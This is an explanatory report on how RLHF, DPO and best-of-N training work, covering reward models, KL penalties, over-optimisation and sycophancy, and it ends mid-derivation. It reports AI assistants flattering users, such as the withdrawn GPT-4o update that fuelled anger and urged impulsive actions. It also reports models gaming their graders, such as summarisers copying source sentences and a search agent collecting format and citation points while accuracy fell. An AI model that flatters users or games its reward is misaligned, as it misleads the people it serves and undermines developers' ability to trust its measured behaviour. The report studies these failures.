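# Why assistants trained on human feedback lean towards pleasing users, and why they never fully satisfy their training reward

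## How an assistant is trained on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and pick the ones they prefer. A second network learns to predict their picks by scoring answers, and training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Developers used this method to turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It had a large effect early on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

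Assistants trained on human approval lean towards pleasing the person they are talking to, which sometimes makes their answers less accurate. They also fall short of the highest score available in training. Explaining both tendencies starts with how the training works.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user writes: "Since we only use 10% of our brains, how can I train the other 90%?" The premise is a myth. In answer A, the assistant praises the question, accepts the figure and lists exercises for unlocking the rest. In answer B, it explains that people use virtually all of the brain, then lists habits that help memory and concentration. (The prompt, the answers and the numbers attached to them below are invented.)

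Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. That text contains both myths and their debunkings, so the network can continue a prompt by repeating a myth, correcting it, or doing neither. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced another question and an invented dialogue about enlightenment. Pretraining also doesn't ensure what Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call for in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which is that a model should learn about a misconception that half of people hold without asserting it in half of its answers.

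In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers and the network learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. This produces a usable assistant, which later training starts from. Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The model at this stage is the base policy. Suppose 30% of its answers to the brain question resemble A and 70% resemble B.

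Next, the developer collects comparisons. The base policy produces several answers to the same prompt, and a paid rater picks the better one or ranks them all. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. Developers ask for comparisons because people struggle to give consistent numerical scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 62 choose A, which is friendlier and answers the question as the user put it.

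The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges the answers at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 unlabelled prompts, and for their largest model it took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

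### From choices to scores

The link between raters' choices and the reward model's scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.7, the difference is 0.5, and A's chance is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 62%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

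Fitting works by adjusting the network until the choices that raters made become as probable as possible under this formula. Every time a rater picks A, the adjustment widens the gap between the scores, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to B. Every time a rater picks B, it narrows the gap in proportion to the probability of A. At a gap of 0.5 the two pushes cancel, since 62 × 0.38 equals 38 × 0.62, and the scores settle there. (In practice a single contractor labels most comparisons, so the network has to infer the 62% from many similar cases.)

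Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change any prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift theirs to make the example answers their contractors wrote average zero. The gap between two scores depends on how many raters chose A, not on how much they cared. If 62 people found A slightly nicer and 38 found it badly misleading, the gap is still 0.5. The truth about brains affects the score only to the extent that raters knew it or checked it, and cared whether the answer got it right.

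### Three ways to use the score

Policy-gradient training uses the score to update the model's weights. The algorithm compares each answer's score with the expected score for that prompt. If 30% of answers are like A and 70% are like B, the expected score is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.85, so A scores 0.35 above it and B 0.15 below. The update makes A more probable and B less so, and training repeats this process across thousands of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages large changes at each step. The clipping rule in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes the incentive to push the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1. A separate penalty for moving away from the base policy limits drift over the whole run.

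Best-of-N selection does not change the model's weights. The developer draws N answers from the base policy, scores them all and delivers the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat N as a way to adjust optimisation pressure. In the brain question, if every answer like A outscores every answer like B, the user gets B only when all N draws are B. The user therefore gets A 76% of the time with N = 4 and more than 99% of the time with N = 16. The size of the score gap makes no difference, because selection depends only on the order. Real scores overlap, so the effect is usually milder, but an answer that 62 raters in 100 prefer can still be the one that nearly every user receives.

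Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues show that a policy already implies a score for each answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the base policy, multiplied by a constant. (A further term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison.) They put this score into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the raters' choices. Each comparison pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, most strongly when the implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. The raters' 62–38 split therefore still shapes the policy. With the constant set to 1 and A and B as the only answers, fitting stops once the odds of A against B have grown by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65,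 which takes A from 30% of answers to about 41%. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling sentiment and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### Rater, reward model, developer, user

It's common to say that an assistant learns "human preferences". The phrase runs together parties that know different things and want different things.

Raters are paid, and they usually judge responses to prompts that somebody else wrote. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their raters could not see a prompt's context and might misread what its author wanted. The reward model is a network that imperfectly imitates raters. In one of the team's experiments, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices made by other raters. Both figures are close to the rate at which the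 raters agreed with each other, about 73%.

The developer chooses the raters, writes their instructions and decides what else counts towards the reward, and these decisions affect how the model behaves. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that this is partly why their model, InstructGPT, gave long hedging answers to simple questions. They also deliberately based the reward on different priorities from the final evaluation. Raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the evaluation they put first truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about.

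The user types the prompt and is affected by the answer. When a business builds a product on the model, the user and the developer's paying customer may be different people. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants people to spend as long as possible on a platform. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the arrangement a proxy, because developers assume that what contractors reward in a controlled setting matches what users want later. If the rater chooses A for the brain question, the user may spend a month on useless exercises, at no loss to the rater.

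### Who supplied the judgements, then and now

The founding work relied on small groups of contractors. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Each comparison took them three to five seconds. About an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

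Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019. Labelers from the data company Scale AI chose the best of four text continuations or summaries. Text was harder to judge. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with Scale's labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one of the summary tasks. The summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and some labelers seem to have treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. This is an early case of a model learning its raters' shortcuts as well as their judgement. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

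Some companies still pay people to compare answers. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. But the reward at a large laboratory now combines many signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. Users can therefore act as raters, without pay or instructions. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. It withdrew the update within days, judging it too sycophantic. Anthropic also says on its Transparency Hub that training data may include user feedback.

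For some tasks, a program can grade the answer by comparing a mathematical result with a known solution or running code against tests, so the judgment of correctness doesn't depend on anyone's taste. For open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as checklists of weighted criteria for each prompt and describes as increasingly the default. Another language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the results are added up to give a score. A rubric for the brain question might award points for correcting the 10% figure, and B would then score higher than A, however pleasing A was. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which a mix of checkable and rubric rewards outperformed either one alone.

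Among published work, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has moved furthest from conventional reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it dropped them for hard-to-check tasks and uses the model being trained as the judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations. That reduces the influence of raters' passing impressions, but it makes everything depend on the judge, a drawback that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) attributes to rubric rewards in general. This report uses "grader" for whatever assigns the score, whether a person, a reward model, a program or another language model.

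### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. Answer A is a factual example, provided that the model could have answered correctly. An assistant that gives the 10% figure even when simply asked how much of the brain people use has a gap in its knowledge. A sycophantic assistant answers that neutral question correctly but abandons that answer once a user has stated the wrong one. Shapira and colleagues make the same distinction and exclude errors that a model makes without any hint of the user's view.

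A single reply may not show whether a model is deferring to the user or making a mistake for another reason. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that some experts believe it helps the brain out of its altered state. This looks like deference, but Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model accepted the false premise because few of its training prompts contained one, so it had little training in rejecting them.

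A user might draft a message cutting off contact with her sister, who missed the user's birthday dinner, and ask an assistant how it reads. A sycophantic assistant calls the message brave and offers to sharpen it. A sensible friend would first ask whether the sister had given a reason. The assistant's reply contains no false statement, but it resembles what OpenAI reported about the withdrawn GPT-4o update, which went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Researchers differ on whether such cases count as sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues measure only agreement with false beliefs, and note that others extend the term to emotional validation, uncritical moral endorsement and unearned praise for the user's work.

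## Why training stops short of the highest reward

Sycophantic answers can score well, but training does not produce a model that gives only top-scoring answers. Developers cause part of this shortfall deliberately, by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point and by stopping training while the score is still rising. The rest arises because comparisons between answers can't measure everything, training signals conflict, and nobody normally computes a reward once the model is talking to users.

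### The penalty for leaving the base policy

The reinforcement learning step usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the base policy rarely gives. The number β sets the optimisation strength, so a large β makes moving away cheap. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter this way. Many papers use it for the inverse.)

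The policy that maximises $J$ has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Each answer's base probability gets multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \log Z\right]$. Substituting this into $J$ makes the $\pi_0$ terms cancel, which leaves

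$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$$

The policy has no effect on $\log Z$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so $J$ is highest at $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The base policy gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The average reward before training is 0.5. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and at β = 3 they are 1, 20.1 and 403.

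| β | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 86% | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| no limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The average approaches 2 as β grows but does not reach it at any finite β. Always giving the best answer would earn the full 2 points, but at β = 3 a penalty of 2.30/3 would reduce that to 1.23, below the optimum's 1.28. At β = 1, always giving the best answer would leave −0.30, which is worse than not training at all.

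The effect is clearer with rare answers. Suppose the base policy produces a particular answer once in a million tries, and that answer scores 10 points above everything else. At β = 1, training increases its odds by a factor of about 22,000, but it still appears only about 2% of the time.

Real training does not always follow the formula exactly. According to Lambert, PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a later algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, adds it directly to the training loss. Some recipes have no penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and maths reasoning, omitted it because the policy and the base model together did not fit in the memory of two processors.

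Other developers keep the penalty but change the model it measures distance from. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long reasoning runs that periodically reset the reference policy to a recent version of the model. If every stage ran to its optimum, each would multiply the probabilities by $e^{\beta r}$ again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that k stages should therefore end where one stage with a k-times larger β would. Three stages at β = 1 would bring the three-answer example to 1.85. In that paper's experiments, the reward model's scores behaved roughly as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than without. The formula can't account for this difference because it describes only the end point of training, not the steps leading to it.

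### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum as the result of Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, $e^{\beta r}$ is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and the trained policy is the posterior. In the three-answer example, the best answer has a prior of 10%. At β = 1, the evidence favours it over the worst answer by a factor of 7.39, which raises its probability to 34%. On this reading, an average reward of 1.06 is the correct result and not a failure to reach 2, because finite evidence doesn't make an unlikely hypothesis certain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the penalty determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence, from close to absolute truth when the penalty is very weak to grounds for only a modest update when it is strong.

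Without the penalty, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied. They argue that collapse would be undesirable even with a perfect reward. That seems right for an assistant, since someone who asks for a bedtime story on two nights probably wants two different stories. They also point out that if a model keeps a full spread of answers, the spread gives some indication of how uncertain the model is.

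Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading gives little help in choosing β and does not explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. One possible explanation comes from a simple case in which the base policy's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The optimum at strength β then raises the average by $\beta\sigma^2$ at a KL divergence of $\beta^2\sigma^2/2$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Doubling the gain from two standard deviations to four therefore raises the KL divergence from 2 nats to 8.

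### Stopping early because the score is a proxy

Developers could raise β, drop the penalty or train for longer. They hold back because of over-optimisation, where a higher score eventually stops meaning a better answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

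With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, and the gold score set to zero at the start, two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ governs the early gains and $b$ the later decline, and both take different values for the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance all the gains are gone. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve to selections from up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. (Best-of-N moves the policy very little by this measure. Its KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so even N = 60,000 is only about 10 nats away.)

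Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their scores stayed more reliable as the policy was optimised against them. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's, so it did not over-optimise sooner.

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why raising the reward model's score can fail to improve answers as much as the score suggests. If the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high. The share of the gain in score that reflects better quality equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. That share is always positive, so this noise slows improvement but can't reverse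 it. When quality falls as the score rises, they attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

In these experiments, adding the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but not the gold score, so its effect on true quality resembled that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO against an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The two findings are compatible because a run with neither the penalty nor early stopping moves further from the starting policy. In the 2025 paper, the penalty became unnecessary once the reward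 model had been retrained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers.

By 2024, early stopping was widely accepted. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Simon Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check" and said that developers can't run RLHF for too long because the model learns to game it. The pattern also holds for methods with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO-style training well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

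Because a gold model stands in for human raters, these curves reflect only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. Gao and colleagues note that the experiments don't cover cases where raters themselves choose an answer that only looks good.

### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty can protect against a flawed reward. They treat the reward as true value plus error, and find that the outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

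Suppose the base policy's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail. One answer in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average score by at least 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. A policy that instead gives one-in-a-trillion answers, which score above a million, 0.001% of the time also raises the average by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. If the probability of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, a light tail, giving answers above either threshold equally often would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

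With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an enormous reward while staying almost identical to the base policy and giving answers that are, on average, hardly any better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. By contrast, they prove that if true value has no upper limit, and errors are light-tailed and independent of it, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty is weakened.

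They then examined two open reward models. Scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Scores on random text were harder to interpret, but were consistent with light tails. A search for adversarial inputs also found little to exploit. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, but would be about 13 nats away from the base policy.

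Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, which shouldn't happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of quality. For example, a reward model might score excellent and terrible answers exactly but make large random errors on middling ones. Selecting for very high scores would then mostly pick out middling answers that happened to be scored far too high, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

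### What work in 2025 and 2026 changed

Newer evidence mostly supports light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the upper end of reward distributions closely follows a truncated normal curve. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had to create heavy tails artificially, for example by raising scores to powers of up to 10. With those scores and a KL penalty, a stronger evaluator's ratings rose and then collapsed. The ratings did not collapse when the penalty used Rényi divergence, a related measure that grows faster when an answer becomes many times more likely than before. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore remains mostly a theoretical worry for ordinary reward models.

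But a score with light tails can still be unsafe to optimise. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tested reward models from near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard on problems with checkable answers. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the spread of scores suggested that wrong ones may dominate the very top. This can happen even when both sets of scores are normally distributed. If correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, about one correct answer in 32,000 scores above 5, compared with one wrong answer in 160. Picking the highest-scoring answer then helps when there are a few to choose from but does harm when there are a great many.

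Over-optimisation also occurs with the rubric rewards that developers increasingly use for open-ended tasks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to a separate set of hard medical questions using both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Hiding a random 30–50% of the rubric criteria at each step reduced the decline but did not stop it.

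There is now a better estimate of how far more data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further movement brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. More data moves that point slowly. Taken literally, doubling the achievable gain from 1,000 comparisons would need $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion. The predicted dependence on data fitted their measurements closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ did almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992). The tests used best-of-N selection and a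 reweighting of sampled answers. Nobody has yet checked the law with human raters or with actual policy training.

Researchers disagree about whether decline is inevitable. Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF", because the reward is itself a learned model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall of true reward as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) objects that with an imperfect proxy, true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. For example, a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting on it can't systematically do harm. The objection is sound, but developers can't assume that a reward model's errors are this harmless, and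 they can't tell when true reward peaks without a better judge than the one they're training against. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still finds over-optimisation across alignment methods and model sizes.

### No score counts as enough

When a reward is learned from comparisons, "the highest reward" is hard to define. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so each prompt can have its own arbitrary constant. A developer could add 100 to every score for the brain question and nothing to the scores for a pasta recipe, and the optimal policy would stay the same, because the factor $e^{100\beta}$ appears in every term and cancels. Two equally good answers to different prompts may therefore score 101 and 1.

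The scores also have no natural maximum. If every rater prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry formula has no finite best fit, because each comparison widens the gap between their scores. In practice the gap stays finite because the fitting stops. Some answer must still score highest among all answers of limited length, but nobody knows which. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences above $10^{2000}$, and policy-gradient training learns only from the answers it samples.

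The updates also depend on how far an answer scores above or below the average for its prompt. GRPO calculates this average from a group of sampled answers. In the three-answer example, the average starts at 0.5, so the answer worth 1 point is half a point above average and training makes it more likely. Once the average reaches 1.85, the same score is 0.85 below average, and training makes the answer less likely. When every answer in a group scores the same, the reward part of the update is zero, whether the answers are all excellent or all poor.

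A model can get very close to the highest reward when the reward has a fixed maximum. A rubric score, for example, can't exceed 100%, and a maths answer is right or wrong. In the runs by Yang and colleagues without hidden criteria, the 8-billion-parameter models averaged 98% of the available training reward in medicine and 95% in science late in training. Meanwhile, the stronger judge's ratings of their answers to other questions were falling.

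### Signals and raters that conflict

When a developer combines several signals, there may be no answer that scores highest on all of them. Suppose the two answers to the brain question keep their approval scores, 1.2 for the one that accepts the myth and 0.7 for the one that corrects it, and the developer adds 1 point for accuracy. The correction wins with 1.7, which is still below the 2.2 that an answer with both the higher approval score and the accuracy point would earn. If accuracy were worth only 0.3 points, the myth would win by 1.2 to 1.0, so the winner depends on how much weight the developer gives each signal. The KL penalty is another competing term, as Korbak and colleagues show by writing it as part of the reward.

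Adding reward signals together also lets a model offset a low score on one with high scores on others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that could earn separate points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded and for following the format. During training, the reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum output length did not help, and the team concluded that the structure of the reward was at fault. *Aryabhata 2* multiplies its accuracy and format scores instead of adding them, so an answer that scores zero on either earns nothing.

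Raters also disagree with each other. In the early projects that Korbak and colleagues list, annotators agreed with one another 68–72% of the time and with the researchers 63–77% of the time. If 62 raters in 100 prefer one answer, a model that always gives it still disappoints the other 38. Sometimes one score per answer can't represent the disagreement. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, and whichever answer the model gives, two-thirds of the raters would have preferred one particular alternative.

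### No reward during the conversation

After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed. If a user writes "that was useless", the message becomes part of the text that the model is continuing, so the next reply may well be different, but no reward model scores the exchange and the weights are not updated. The assistant's behavior comes from tendencies that it learned in earlier training, though whether it also acts on beliefs about what a grader would reward is disputed. Best-of-N selection on live traffic is an exception, because a reward model scores several candidate replies before the user sees one.

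Feedback can still reach a later model, as users' thumbs ratings did in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Lambert suggests that developers may also start using implicit signals, such as when a user asks for a new answer, closes the tab or writes an angry message. A developer can train a new reward model on such data or add it to the reward directly. The user who complained doesn't benefit until a new version comes out, and their complaint is only one of a great many data points behind it.

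Repeating the cycle also reduces over-optimisation, because each new reward model learns from the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. Going from one round to four adds $1.39\,bd$, and gaining that much again takes sixteen rounds in total. They calculated this without testing it experimentally, but it fits the survey's conclusion that retraining reward models slows over-optimisation with diminishing returns.

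### Which reasons depend on approval

| What keeps reward below its maximum | Choice or limit | With a reward unrelated to approval |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Choice | Applies wherever developers include it |
| Early stopping | Choice, forced by an imperfect score | Applies unless the score measures exactly what the developer wants |
| No fixed scale or top | Limit of comparisons | Doesn't apply to pass/fail checks or rubrics, though updates are still relative |
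| Conflicting signals | Limit, though developers choose the weights | Applies |
| Disagreeing raters | Limit | Doesn't apply when a program does the grading |
| No reward after release | Choice | Applies |

Little in this list is specific to pleasing people. Lambert notes that developers also use the KL penalty when training reasoning models on checkable answers, and the search agent in *What Broke & Why* over-optimised a reward that did not depend on anyone's approval. Using human raters adds two difficulties. Their comparisons set no absolute standard, and they disagree with one another.

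The shortfall therefore does little to explain why assistants lean towards users. The formula for the optimum shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers long before the reward nears its maximum. In the three-answer example, setting β = 1 achieves little more than a third of the possible gain in reward but more than triples the frequency of the top-scoring answer. If agreeing with the user scores higher than correcting them, a developer who stops training early will still get a model that agrees more often than it did before.

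## The view that assistants agree because raters prefer agreement

Agreement might score higher because the people comparing answers like it. They tend to pick answers that side with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers highly, and reinforcement learning makes them more common. The researcher Ajeya Cotra raised a version of this worry in 2021, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found evidence for it in comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. Shapira and colleagues give the fullest statement, with proofs, starting with how optimising any given reward changes behaviour and then working back to the raters.

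### What a reward does to behaviour

Take any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user, and write $g(y)$ for its value. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and divides by $Z$, so the average of $g$ after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Since $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]$, subtracting the average before training gives

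$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to get larger multipliers, and negative when they tend to get smaller ones. It depends only on the reward and the answers the base policy already gives.

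Suppose the three answers from the earlier example, which scored 0, 1 and 2, are 100, 150 and 200 words long. Training at β = 1 raises their average length from 125 words to 153, although nobody set out to reward length. George Price derived the same relationship for natural selection. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the trait's average shifts by its covariance with fitness, divided by average fitness.

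Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let $U(y)$ be the chance that a draw from the base policy scores no higher than $y$. An answer is selected when the other $N-1$ draws all score no higher, so selection multiplies its probability by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$ and changes the average of $g$ by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,\,U^{N-1})$.

### Agreeing or correcting

For sycophancy, let $g$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers under the base policy, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. The covariance then becomes a comparison of two averages:

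$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $p'$ is the share of agreeing answers after training. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Put another way, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

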